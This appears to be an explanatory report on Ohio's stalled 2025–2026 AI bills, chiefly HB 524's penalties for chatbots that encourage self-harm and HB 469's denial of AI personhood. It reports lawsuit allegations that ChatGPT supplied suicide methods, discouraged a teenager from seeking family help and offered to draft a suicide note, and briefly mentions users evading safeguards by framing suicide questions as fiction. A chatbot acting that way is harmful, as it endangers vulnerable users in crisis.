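# Ohio's stalled artificial intelligence bills at the end of 2026

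## What was reported in November 2026, and how an Ohio bill passes or dies

Ohio's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of Representatives with 99 members and a Senate with 33. Each General Assembly lasts two years, and the 136th covers 2025 and 2026. During that term, members of both parties proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI), including penalties for developers whose chatbots encourage self-harm, limits on deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings in which a person seems to do or say something they did not), and a ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material. None had become law by November 2026, with less than two months of the term left.

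On 9 November, Morgan Trau (2026), a statehouse reporter for the Cleveland television station WEWS, wrote in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state still had "no substantial artificial intelligence regulations". Trau added that lawmakers of both parties were trying to change this before a December deadline. The Ohio Capital Journal, a news site that follows state government, counted eight AI bills waiting in one House committee. Brian Ford (2026) repeated that count on the radio three days after Trau's report, in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*.

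That committee is the House Technology and Innovation Committee, chaired by Rep. Thad Claggett, a Republican from Newark. Claggett, who as chairman decides whether the committee votes at all, said that none of the eight bills was ready for a vote before the legislature's mid-December deadline. In May, when Trau asked legislative leaders why the AI bills had not moved, Senate President Rob McColley had said that committees needed time but that he hoped for a result "before the end of the year", according to WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*.

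### The AI bills in the House

It is not certain which eight bills the Ohio Capital Journal counted. Four AI bills are listed in Claggett's committee. The Ohio House's *Technology and Innovation Committee Bills* lists House Bill (HB) 185, the House's hearing records list HB 469 and HB 628, and the tracking service BillTrack50 lists HB 524. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a tracker that does not name the committees, shows four more measures in House committees in March 2026.

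| Measure | Lead sponsors | Purpose | Progress | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 185 | Adam Mathews, Ty Mathews | Protect a person's image and voice; prohibit certain deepfakes | In committee | Technology and Innovation |
| HB 469 | Thad Claggett | Declare AI systems nonsentient; deny them legal personhood | At least three hearings, the third on 13 November 2025 | Technology and Innovation |
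| HB 524 | Christine Cockley, Ty Mathews | Penalize developers whose AI encourages self-harm or violence | Fourth hearing on 24 March 2026 | Technology and Innovation |
| HB 628 | Ty Mathews | License organizations that work to reduce AI risks | At least two hearings, the second on 11 March 2026 | Technology and Innovation |
| HB 525 | Christine Cockley, Ty Mathews | Regulate AI in therapy services | In committee | Unconfirmed |
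| HB 579 | Jean Schmidt | Regulate health insurers' use of AI | In committee | Unconfirmed |
| HB 663 | Christine Cockley, Tex Fischer | Create an AI study commission | In committee | Unconfirmed |
| HCR 31 | Christine Cockley | Urge Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws | In committee | Unconfirmed |

The eight measures in the table are not necessarily the ones on the Journal's list. A reporter counting bills might well leave out HCR 31, because it is a concurrent resolution, which states the legislature's opinion and makes no law. HB 786, on AI-made child sexual abuse material, could be on the list, since WCPO included it among the stalled bills in May. The House Technology and Innovation Committee has already voted out one AI measure, HB 392, which would restrict local and state agency rules on computing. The Ohio General Assembly labels one version of that bill "As Reported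 by the House Technology and Innovation Committee".

If HB 469 is one of the eight, which seems likely, then the chairman's verdict of "not ready" took in his own bill.

One House committee accounts for much of the delay, but not all of it, because the Senate has AI bills of its own. Claggett has no say over those unless they pass the Senate and reach the House. The most prominent, Senate Bill (SB) 163, covers simulated child pornography, identity fraud and watermarks on AI-generated content. It was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in March, according to the Ohio House's *Ohio lawmakers grappling with how to regulate AI*.

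### From introduction to the governor's desk

The Ohio Senate's website tracks each House bill through nine steps: introduction, committee, committee report and floor vote in the House, the same four in the Senate, and delivery to the governor. HB 525, the therapy bill, had completed two of these steps, according to the Senate's page *Regards use of artificial intelligence in therapy services*.

A bill begins when a member files it with the clerk, who gives it a number. Under the Ohio Constitution, each chamber must consider a bill on three different days, unless two-thirds of that chamber's members vote to suspend the requirement. The three considerations are introduction, referral to a committee, and the full chamber's debate and vote. In the House, the Rules and Reference Committee chooses where each bill goes. A bill can move from introduction to referral in about a week. Claggett introduced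 HB 469 on 23 September 2025 and the House referred it on 1 October, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. HB 524 went through the same steps between 15 and 22 October, according to the site's page on that bill.

Hearings come next, and they usually take longer. An Ohio committee normally hears a bill's sponsors first, then supporters, then opponents and "interested parties", who comment without taking a side. HB 524's sponsors testified on 4 November 2025 and its supporters on 3 February 2026. The fourth hearing, on 24 March, 160 days after the bill was introduced, was open to supporters, opponents and interested parties. The constitution sets no minimum number of hearings, so a committee can move faster by holding fewer or scheduling them close together.

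Committee members may amend a bill, which adds the prefix "Am." to its number, or replace its text with a substitute, which adds "Sub." When the chairman calls a vote and a majority of the committee approves, the committee "reports" the bill, which sends it on towards the full House.

A reported bill still needs a place on the floor calendar. Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican from Lima, controls which bills the House takes up and appoints the committee chairs. Doug Oplinger (2026) writes in *Monitoring the Ohio Lame-Duck Session*, an opinionated newsletter for citizens who want to lobby their legislators, that Huffman "guides all legislation". This is a fair description of the House but overstates his role slightly, since the Speaker does not run the Senate. To pass, a bill needs a majority of all members, not only those present, which is 50 votes in the House and 17 in the Senate.

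The other chamber then repeats the process. HB 766, a House bill on an awareness month, began this stage on 10 June 2026, when senators referred it to their Government Oversight and Reform Committee, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026). If senators change a House bill, the House must vote on the changes. That vote can be a formality. On 13 May, the House accepted Senate amendments to a bill on identity cards for prisoners by 90 votes to none, according to the Ohio House's *House Journal* (2026). If the House rejects the changes, the two chambers can appoint a conference committee to negotiate a common text.

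A bill goes last to the governor, who has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law. In spending bills, the governor can also veto individual appropriations. Three-fifths of the members of each chamber can override a veto. Most new laws take effect 90 days after the governor files them with the secretary of state. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, was unlikely to block the main AI proposals. WCPO reported that in his State of the State address in March, he asked for legal tools to hold technology companies "criminally and civilly accountable".

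### What a chairman can do by not calling a vote

A committee chairman sets the agenda and can leave a bill off it for the rest of the term. The bill then dies without a recorded vote, so no member has to explain opposing it. The chairman can also hold hearings on a bill without calling a vote, as Claggett has for several AI bills. HB 524 had its fourth hearing in March, and the committee still hadn't voted to send it to the floor when the November reports came out more than seven months later.

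An earlier AI bill, SB 217, made less progress. It would have required watermarks on AI output and made simulated child pornography a crime. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee in February 2024, but the committee never scheduled a hearing, according to Jeremy Werner's *Ohio Proposes New Regulations on AI* (2024), a post on the site of the AI-auditing firm BABL AI.

The Speaker appoints committee chairmen and can pressure them, replace them or have a bill sent to a different committee. When a bill sits in committee for a year, it is reasonable to infer that the Speaker agrees with the delay or does not mind it enough to intervene.

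Ordinary members have one way around both of them. House rules allow a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from its committee if a majority of the House, 50 members, sign. This is very hard for a bill that mostly Democrats support. BillTrack50 lists 20 sponsors and cosponsors for HB 524, 16 Democrats and four Republicans. Democrats won 34 House seats in 2024. If all 34 Democrats and the four Republican sponsors signed, the petition would have 38 names and would still need 12 more Republicans, each of whom would be openly defying the Speaker. Even if the petition succeeded, the Speaker's allies would still control the floor, and the bill would still have to go through every step in the Senate.

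### The end of the term

Ohio bills carry over from the first year of a General Assembly to the second, but not from one General Assembly to the next. The 136th General Assembly ends on 31 December 2026, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, however many hearings it has had. The 137th convenes on 4 January 2027. Sponsors who want to try again must reintroduce the bill under a new number, wait for a new referral and start the hearings over, although the testimony from 2025 and 2026 remains on file.

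Sponsors often reintroduce expired bills, and some then pass. SB 217's provisions on watermarks, identity fraud and simulated child pornography returned this term as SB 163, which now faces expiry too. The House let a higher-education bill die at the end of 2024, when then-Speaker Jason Stephens argued that it lacked the votes. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry Cirino, vowed to bring it back in 2025 without concessions, according to the law firm Benesch's review of that session. He reintroduced it as Senate Bill 1, and DeWine signed it in March 2025. Expiry in December may therefore delay a bill by only a few months if the leaders of the new legislature want it, but without their backing a sponsor can end up reintroducing the same bill every two years.

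The lame-duck session runs from the November election to the end of the term. Republicans had a particular reason to use it in 2026 because Democrat Amy Acton had won the governorship and takes office on 11 January. In *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end*, published by Axios on 24 November, Tyler Buchanan (2026) wrote that Republicans were hurrying to pass their priorities before then. The article covered abortion, guns, diversity programs and data centers, but not AI regulation.

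### Whether there was still time

Legislative leaders set the mid-December deadline by choosing the sitting days, and they could in principle add more up to 31 December, though few members want to meet during Christmas week. Floor sessions tend to fall on Wednesdays and committee meetings on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Jo Ingles (2026) reported in *Republicans in Ohio Senate send controversial abortion-related bills to DeWine* that the Senate sent two abortion bills to DeWine when it sat on 18 November. The Ohio Senate's *Judiciary Committee Committee Meeting* (2026) lists a Senate Judiciary Committee meeting on 1 December, the next fixed date after Thanksgiving on 26 November. If "mid-December" includes the week of the 14th, the legislature had two working weeks left as of 6 December.

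Suppose Claggett had called a vote on HB 524 in mid-November. The bill had already had two of its three considerations in the House, so the committee could have reported it one day and the House passed it the next. The Senate would then have needed three separate days for introduction, referral and final passage, with at least one committee meeting in between. At one or two floor sessions a week, these roughly five sitting days would just have fit into the month before the deadline, if nobody in the Senate wanted long hearings or a different text. DeWine's ten days would have run out around the end of December, well before Acton's inauguration.

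By 6 December, very little time was left for a bill to follow the same path. The Senate could still make it possible by suspending the three-day rule, which takes 22 votes. Republicans held 24 of the 33 seats after the 2024 election, so their leaders could do this without Democratic votes. Leaders could also skip most of the steps by adding AI language to a bill that had already passed one chamber. Such additions are familiar at the end of a session, but the constitution limits each bill to one subject, which narrows the choice of bill.

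In June 2026, lawmakers spent two days passing as many bills as they could before the summer recess, according to Trau (2026), in *Here's what passed before Ohio lawmakers went on summer recess*. They also tried to send DeWine a package of data center rules as an amended version of HB 646. That attempt failed late on the Wednesday night because House members objected to extending a tax break, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). The legislature can move a bill in days when the House, the Senate and their leaders agree on the text, but the AI bills had not reached a vote in their first committee. As of 6 December, they will probably expire with the term.

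## Chatbot restrictions: House Bill 524 and penalties for encouraging self-harm

HB 524 is the main chatbot bill in Claggett's committee. Reps. Christine Cockley, a Columbus Democrat, and Ty Mathews, a Findlay Republican, introduced it less than two months after the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over their son's suicide. The bill would let Ohio's attorney general take companies to court if their AI encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Few people have publicly criticized that aim, but the bill leaves several important points unclear, including the maximum penalty.

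### Who and what the bill covers

Under the central rule of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 524*, no person may "develop or deploy" in Ohio an AI model or application that "encourages any user" to engage in self-harm or in harming another person. In Ohio law a "person" can be a company. Deploying AI means building it into software or a business workflow, or making it available to consumers in the state. The rule would therefore apply to OpenAI and to a clinic or shop that uses another company's model for the chat window on its website. It makes no exception for small companies. It also has no age limit, so it would protect adults as well as teenagers, who have been the main focus of the debate.

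The bill defines self-harm as any attempt to physically injure oneself, including suicide, but it does not define "harming another person" or limit that phrase to physical harm. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot breaks the rule by urging a user to humiliate a former partner.

The lack of a definition for "encourages" is a bigger problem. A chatbot that tells someone to go through with a suicide is encouraging it under any definition. It is much less clear whether a court would say the same of a chatbot that agrees life seems hopeless, or that drafts a suicide note at the user's request. A more detailed law, enacted in New York in October 2026, lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companion chatbots may not use with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

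HB 524 also wouldn't require a chatbot to tell a distressed user where to get help. Cleveland.com's *Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm* (2026) counted Ohio among the states seeking to make chatbots provide mental health information. A developer might well add such messages to lower its legal risk, but a chatbot that ignored a user's distress without encouraging self-harm would comply with the bill.

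### How the attorney general would enforce it

The attorney general could investigate, after a complaint or on the office's own initiative, if there is "reason to believe" that someone has broken the rule, is breaking it or is preparing to. Investigators could put witnesses under oath and subpoena relevant material, which for a chatbot company would presumably include conversation logs and safety tests. The company would have 20 days after receiving a subpoena to ask a court to narrow or cancel it. The attorney general would have to keep the company's identity and the findings confidential unless they became public in enforcement proceedings or the company agreed in writing to their release.

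House Bill 524 would let the attorney general give a company "an opportunity to cease and desist" and suspend the investigation in the meantime, but only a court could compel the company to stop, by granting an injunction. *H.B. 524 Bill Analysis* (2025), by Nick Thomas of the Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's nonpartisan research office, describes the power the same way. Some news reports, including Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025), overstate it by saying that the attorney general could issue cease-and-desist orders.

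A company could also end the investigation by signing an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise to follow the law. The attorney general could require it to reimburse consumers as part of the deal. Signing would not count as evidence of guilt. But if the company later broke its promise, the breach would be *prima facie* evidence of a violation, enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebutted it.

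If the two sides didn't settle, the attorney general could sue in a court of common pleas, the main trial court in each Ohio county. The state could seek an injunction, damages on behalf of affected Ohioans, and civil penalties, which are fines a court can impose without a criminal conviction. Claims for damages or penalties would expire six years after the violation.

HB 524 would not give parents a right to sue. Mathews said that the state should give parents "some type of recourse", according to NBC 4's *Lawmakers seek to create penalties for AI models that encourage suicide* (2026). The bill would do this only indirectly. A parent could complain to the attorney general, who might then recover damages for the family. The bill would not stop parents from suing under existing law.

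The attorney general would deposit any penalties in the state's 9-8-8 Fund, which the Department of Behavioral Health uses to run Ohio's part of the 988 suicide and crisis line. Damages would not go there, because the attorney general would claim them for residents.

The commission's budget staff expect little penalty revenue and few lawsuits. In *H.B. 524 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Jessica Murphy (2026) writes that the attorney general's office usually resolves complaints of this kind without going to court. She expects a minimal increase in court costs and "sporadic and unpredictable" revenue from penalties. The bill gives the attorney general no new funding, so existing staff would absorb the work.

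That forecast is plausible if companies settle quickly. A contested case against a large AI developer would be far more expensive, because the office would need experts to explain how a model produced particular replies, and the developer could afford years of litigation. Any penalty the office won would go to the crisis line, not its own budget, so the office would have a financial reason to accept a company's assurance even when it had a good case.

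### What three conversations could cost

A court could impose up to $50,000 "for each violation". The bill doesn't set different amounts for more or less serious cases or list factors to weigh, so a judge could choose any sum up to the maximum. Cleveland.com's February report called the penalties "graduated", but it was describing the steps from investigation to lawsuit.

The bill also does not define a violation. Suppose a company offers one chatbot in Ohio, and it sends 12 messages that encourage self-harm across three conversations, two with the same user and one with someone else.

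| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot the company deployed | 1 | $50,000 |
| Each user it encouraged | 2 | $100,000 |
| Each conversation | 3 | $150,000 |
| Each encouraging message | 12 | $600,000 |

The first count fits the wording best. The bill prohibits developing or deploying a model that encourages self-harm, and this company deployed one model, however many conversations encouraged self-harm. If it also developed the model, a court might treat that as a second violation. The attorney general could reasonably reply that, on this reading, a company whose chatbot encouraged thousands of people to harm themselves would face the same maximum penalty as one whose chatbot did so once. But courts tend to read unclear penalty laws in the defendant's favor, so $50,000 is the safer prediction.

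A sum of that size would matter little to a major AI company. The injunction and the damages would worry it more, since a court could order changes to the product and the bill does not cap damages. If the sponsors want the penalty itself to deter large developers, they could add a sentence making each conversation a separate violation.

### Six hearings and no opponents on the record

At the sponsors' hearing in November 2025, Rep. Ron Ferguson, a Republican from Jefferson County, supported the concept but wanted to work on the details before a vote, Government Technology reported. He was uneasy about letting the attorney general investigate without a complaint. "I'm a little worried as to what the bar could be," he said. Both sponsors said they were open to different wording.

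Ohio's Consumer Sales Practices Act already gives the attorney general the power that concerned Ferguson. It allows investigations without a complaint when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that a business has broken or is breaking the law. HB 524's "reason to believe" is arguably a lower bar, and the bill also covers violations that a company is only preparing to commit. Copying the Act's standard into the bill would address most of his concern.

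Tony Coder of the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation, Marsha Forson of the Catholic Conference of Ohio and Marc-Dugré Telfort of Unite for Safe Social Media testified in support of the bill on 3 February 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 524* page. Forson argued that the state had a responsibility to ensure that AI development respects human dignity. The page lists no witnesses for the third hearing, on 17 February. Candace Sabers of the bi3 Fund, a health philanthropy, supported the bill at the fourth hearing, in March.

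The committee returned to HB 524 on 9 November, the day of Trau's report, again with no witnesses on the record. The House has scheduled a sixth hearing for 8 December. Passage is still unlikely, but the hearing makes it slightly more likely than Claggett's comments implied. The committee could adopt new wording and vote at the same meeting, and the full House could pass the bill that week, but the Senate would still have to act before the deadline.

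As far as the record shows, the bill's wording did not change in the first four hearings. The committee's page for the bill, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*, lists no amendments for any of them, although the sponsors invited suggestions at the first.

No opponent of House Bill 524 has testified. Ohio Capital Journal's *Ohio bill would prevent people from creating AI models that encourage users* (2026) reported this after the third hearing, and every witness on the House's record since then has also been a supporter. The bill may still have opponents. Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, told NBC 4 that lawmakers should be cautious about regulating such a young industry. Technology companies have generally opposed similar bills, according to Statehouse News Bureau's *Suicide prevention group backs bill to regulate artificial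 intelligence in Ohio* (2026), and they can take their concerns to legislators without testifying.

### The supporters' evidence

Coder told the committee that he had heard from at least four Ohio parents whose children had died by suicide and left suicide letters written by AI, as Cleveland.com reported in *Suicide prevention advocate calls for Ohio to punish AI companies* (2026). Cockley repeated the number at a press conference two weeks later.

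These accounts reached the public second-hand, and the reports don't give dates, the names of the chatbots or any of the conversations. Coder described the evidence on AI's role in Ohio suicides as only anecdotal. The latest state figures he had were for 2023, when 1,777 Ohioans died by suicide, and they didn't include how many had been using a chatbot. The four reported cases could be a small fraction of the true number, since nobody keeps a systematic count.

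HB 524 prohibits only encouragement, so it may not cover a chatbot that writes a suicide note. Writing the note is a bad failure, because the request is an obvious sign of danger, but a chatbot can do it without encouraging the death. The attorney general would need the rest of the conversation to know whether the bill covered any of the four cases. If the sponsors want to be sure the bill covers writing suicide notes, it should mention them.

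Coder also cited research on the quality of chatbots' advice, but news reports differ on whether his 22% figure was a share of teenagers or of answers. NBC 4 reported that about 22% of teenagers who ask AI for mental health advice get an appropriate response, while the Ohio Capital Journal quoted him as saying that the answers were correct 22% of the time. Neither report names the study, and the figure is weak evidence unless we know which chatbots the researchers tested and what they asked.

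Supporters cited a survey to show how common the exposure is. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. According to the Ohio Capital Journal's summary, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month, and 12% used AI for emotional or mental health support.

The survey is decent evidence that many teenagers talk to chatbots about personal matters, but its national sample of 1,060 is too small to give a reliable figure for Ohio alone. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots encourage self-harm. At this level of use, even a very low rate of dangerous replies could affect many people.

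The case of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, prompted the bill. The account of it comes from his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "closest confidant", gave him methods of suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family, according to WOWO's *Ohio House Bill 524 Targets AI Bots That Promote Self-Harm*. The Herald-Star (2026), a Steubenville newspaper, reported their further allegation that ChatGPT offered to write a first draft of his suicide letter.

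Cockley presented much of this to the committee as established fact, in testimony quoted by The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025). In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied the family's claim that ChatGPT had caused his death, blamed his misuse of the product, and argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The suit was still under way the following month, according to Axios' *How states are policing AI in health care* (2025), and no court had by then ruled on whether the allegations were true. If they are true, HB 524 would cover the conduct, because discouraging a suicidal teenager from seeking help while supplying methods almost certainly counts as encouragement.

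### How well the objections hold up

A suicide usually has several causes, and it is difficult to prove that a chatbot's replies were one of them. HB 524 would avoid most of this problem. To win a penalty or an injunction, the attorney general would have to show that the AI encouraged self-harm, but not that the user acted on it; causation would matter only for damages.

Lawson's objection applies to that solution. He told NBC 4 that any new law should concern "the actual harms that are produced" and should not add rules for the technology itself. Mathews replied that no regulation prevents his car from going 175 miles an hour, but there is a penalty for doing it. The comparison is a good answer on causation, since police can fine a speeding driver who hasn't hit anyone. It is less helpful on who should be penalized, because the driver pays a speeding fine, whereas HB 524 would penalize the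 equivalent of the carmaker.

Mathews has also said that the sponsors are "not targeting the research and development" of AI, but the bill's prohibition begins with the word "develop". Deleting that word would make the bill match his description, although a developer that offers its own chatbot to Ohioans would still be liable for deploying it.

The carmaker problem is most serious when a user deliberately bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, for example by claiming that a question about suicide is for a novel. HB 524 does not require the state to prove that the company knew of the danger or was careless, and it provides no defense for a company that tested its model thoroughly and fixed faults quickly. Read literally, the bill would make such a company liable even for a reply that a user spent hours trying to get.

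Cockley answers that developers are "some of the smartest people" and can train their models to put safety first. They can reduce dangerous replies, but no company has built a general-purpose chatbot whose safeguards always hold. In practice the bill relies on the restraint of the attorney general, who could accept an assurance, and of judges, who could set a low penalty. A defense for companies that took reasonable care would be fairer. A complete exemption for replies that users obtain by evading safeguards would go too far, because developers should expect users such as a teenager in crisis who rephrases a question after one refusal.

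A free speech challenge is the more serious legal threat to the bill. AI companies have repeatedly argued that the First Amendment protects their products, WCPO reported. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the First Amendment argument at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after a long virtual relationship with one of its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

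If a chatbot's output is protected speech, the word "encourages" becomes a legal weakness in the bill. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to encourage or advise suicide, but kept the part on assisting it. The case involved William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had urged people online to kill themselves. That decision doesn't bind Ohio, and it concerned a person facing prison rather than a company facing a fine. In 2019, by contrast, Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to carry out his suicide. But prosecutors had proved that Carter's words caused a death, and HB 524 would allow penalties without that proof.

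The state could try to rely on the US Supreme Court's incitement exception from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which covers speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The exception fits badly because suicide is not a crime in Ohio and it is unclear whose intention would count when software produces the words. The bill would stand a better chance in court if it prohibited specific conduct, such as giving self-harm instructions to a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts.

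Federal immunity for online services looks like a weaker defense. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer has a hard time arguing that they came from someone else. Sen. Ron Wyden and former Rep. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't protect AI-generated text. The argument might work better for a shop or clinic that runs another company's model, since the business could say that the developer provided the words.

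Ohio may not need a new law to bring such a case. Cockley told the committee that "there are no protections in place" against AI that suggests harmful behavior. In October 2026, however, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy reported. If they win, Ohio's attorney general could make similar claims under the Consumer Sales Practices Act. HB 524 would still make a case easier to prove, because the state would not have to show that a company had deceived or mistreated a consumer.

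### Two other chatbot bills

A second chatbot bill, HB 813, is probably among the eight in Claggett's committee. Cockley and Rep. Joseph Miller, also a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. LegiList's *HB 813* (2026) lists its committee as "H. TI", apparently short for House Technology and Innovation. The bill was still in committee in August, according to the status page *Regards AI-generated products, AI-systems acting as humans*.

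The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 813* would require companies to tell users clearly whenever an AI system "is acting as or emulating a human person" and to watermark AI-generated content. A company could comply with HB 813 even if its chatbot encouraged self-harm, which HB 524 is meant to stop.

HB 813 has more precise enforcement rules. The attorney general would have to send a company written notice of each alleged violation, and the company could avoid a state lawsuit by fixing every violation within seven days and promising not to repeat them. Penalties would run from $2,500 to $10,000 per instance, and a judge would have to consider the company's intent, its history and the harm it caused. If a chatbot posed as a human in three conversations, and the court treated each as one instance, the total would be between $7,500 and $30,000. Unlike HB 524, the bill would also let people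 harmed by a violation sue for damages. The penalties would go to the state's consumer protection enforcement fund.

HB 813 exempts AI-generated content that a user requests "solely for personal, noncommercial use", and its definition of content includes text. A company could therefore argue that the exemption covers private conversations with an AI companion, where a reminder that the user is not talking to a human would matter most.

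HB 525, on AI in therapy, is not one of the eight. Cockley testified for it in May before the House Health Committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley Testifies in Support of House Bill 525* (2026). That announcement overstates the bill by describing it as a prohibition on using AI for therapy services. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 525*, licensed therapists could still use AI to prepare notes, keep records and find referrals if the client had consented in writing. They could not let it communicate with clients as a therapist would, make independent diagnoses or detect emotions. They would also have to review and approve any treatment plan it drafted.

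HB 525 would penalize therapists, not AI companies. *H.B. 525 Bill Analysis* (Hoskins, 2025) explains that a licensing board could fine a therapist up to $10,000 per violation. The bill would not protect a teenager who asks ChatGPT for advice with no therapist involved.

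## House Bill 469: declaring AI systems nonsentient and denying them legal personhood

Claggett's own bill, HB 469, would declare all AI systems "nonsentient", meaning that they have no feelings or experiences, and deny them legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property, make contracts and be sued. It would also set rules for who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Those rules would matter far more in practice than the bill's ban on marrying AI, which Stephen Colbert mocked on *The Late Show*.

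### What an AI system could not be

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that produces its output by computation. The bill would declare such systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" and provide that none shall "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

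An AI system could not be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system. A company could not appoint one as an officer, director, manager "or similar role". Any such marriage or appointment would be void. An AI system also could not own real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Anything it generated or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The bill doesn't specify who would own the asset if three different companies developed, deployed and operated the system.

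According to Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), Claggett said that AI systems could not be "employees, or employers" under the bill, but the bill has no clause on either. Without personhood, an AI system could not be an employer anyway, since it could not sign an employment contract or own money to pay wages. However, the bill would not stop a company from giving an AI system an employee's work. The word "manager" in the bill could cause disputes, for example over software that assigns shifts to delivery drivers and rates their performance.

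### Who would pay for harm

HB 469 would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" from an AI system, even if someone had misused it. A developer or manufacturer could be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but the AI system itself could not. Owners would have to supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence.

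Signal Ohio reported that the bill would make developers responsible for any harm, but Claggett has said that he doesn't want to blame companies "for somebody misusing their software" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Ohio Capital Journal). The bill's text is less clear than either account. It defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. OpenAI both created ChatGPT and operates it, so an injured person could sue the company as an owner and try to avoid having to prove that ChatGPT was defective. OpenAI would reply that the user, not the company, "directed or employed" the AI in that conversation. A court could accept either argument. If Claggett wants to protect developers from claims over misuse, he needs to narrow the definition of "owner".

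The bill would protect a parent company from liability unless the person suing proved that it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used its corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of other companies to shield itself. Advertising a system as "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone from liability.

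After a death, a serious injury or major property damage, owners or developers would have to notify "the relevant authorities", which the bill doesn't name. The bill sets no fines and assigns no agency to enforce it, so most enforcement would come from private lawsuits. In another sign of unfinished drafting, it defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025), an attorney at the Legislative Service Commission, points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

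### An AI agent's bad contract

Suppose a Toledo bakery uses an AI agent, built by a software company, to order its supplies. The bakery needs 1,000 bags of flour at $20 each, but the agent orders 10,000. The bakery pays for 1,000 bags and refuses the rest. The supplier resells the other 9,000 for $15 each and sues the bakery for the $5 it lost on each bag, or $45,000.

HB 469 has no rule on whether an AI agent's contract binds the business that uses it. Existing law largely covers this, because Ohio's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The supplier would therefore have a good claim with or without the bill, which would mainly affect the bakery's defenses.

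| The bakery's argument | Likely result under HB 469 |
|---|---|
| The AI agent made the deal, so the agent is liable | Fails, because an AI system cannot bear liability |
| The software company sold the agent as "aligned", so we were entitled to trust it | Fails, because the label alone excuses nobody |
| The agent was our purchasing manager, and its appointment was void, so it could not bind us | Probably fails, but the bill makes the argument possible |
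| The supplier should have noticed an obvious mistake | Could succeed under ordinary contract law |

The purchasing manager argument is an unintended result of the bill's wording. Claggett wants to stop companies from using AI to avoid responsibility, but a company could try to use the ban on AI managers to get out of a bad deal. One added sentence would fix this by confirming that AI agents can still make contracts for the businesses that use them.

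The bakery might then try to recover its $45,000 from the software company. HB 469 would allow a claim over a defect "consistent with principles of product liability", but Ohio's product liability law covers tangible goods and does not count a purely financial loss as harm. So the bakery would probably have to rely on its contract with the software company, and that contract may well limit what it can recover.

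Courts would probably reject the "AI did it" defense even without HB 469. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Meeker, 2025) says the bill may make such cases "easier to adjudicate". That seems right for a simple case like Air Canada's, but the bill's definition of "owner" could make cases against developers harder.

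### Why ban a status that no court has granted

No Ohio court is known to have recognized an AI system as a person. Claggett wants the law in place before anyone asks a court to, and told Fox News that he hoped to act before "bad actors start exploiting legal loopholes". He told Evans that Ohio's courts are not ready for "fake systems that portray human activity".

He has a practical reason for the marriage ban too. A spouse can gain powers over a partner's medical care and money, and he doesn't want an AI system to hold them. After the hearing in November 2025, he showed Evans a report that a woman in Japan had married her AI boyfriend. But the ban would add very little, because Ohio's marriage law already applies only to persons and such a wedding would have no legal effect in the state.

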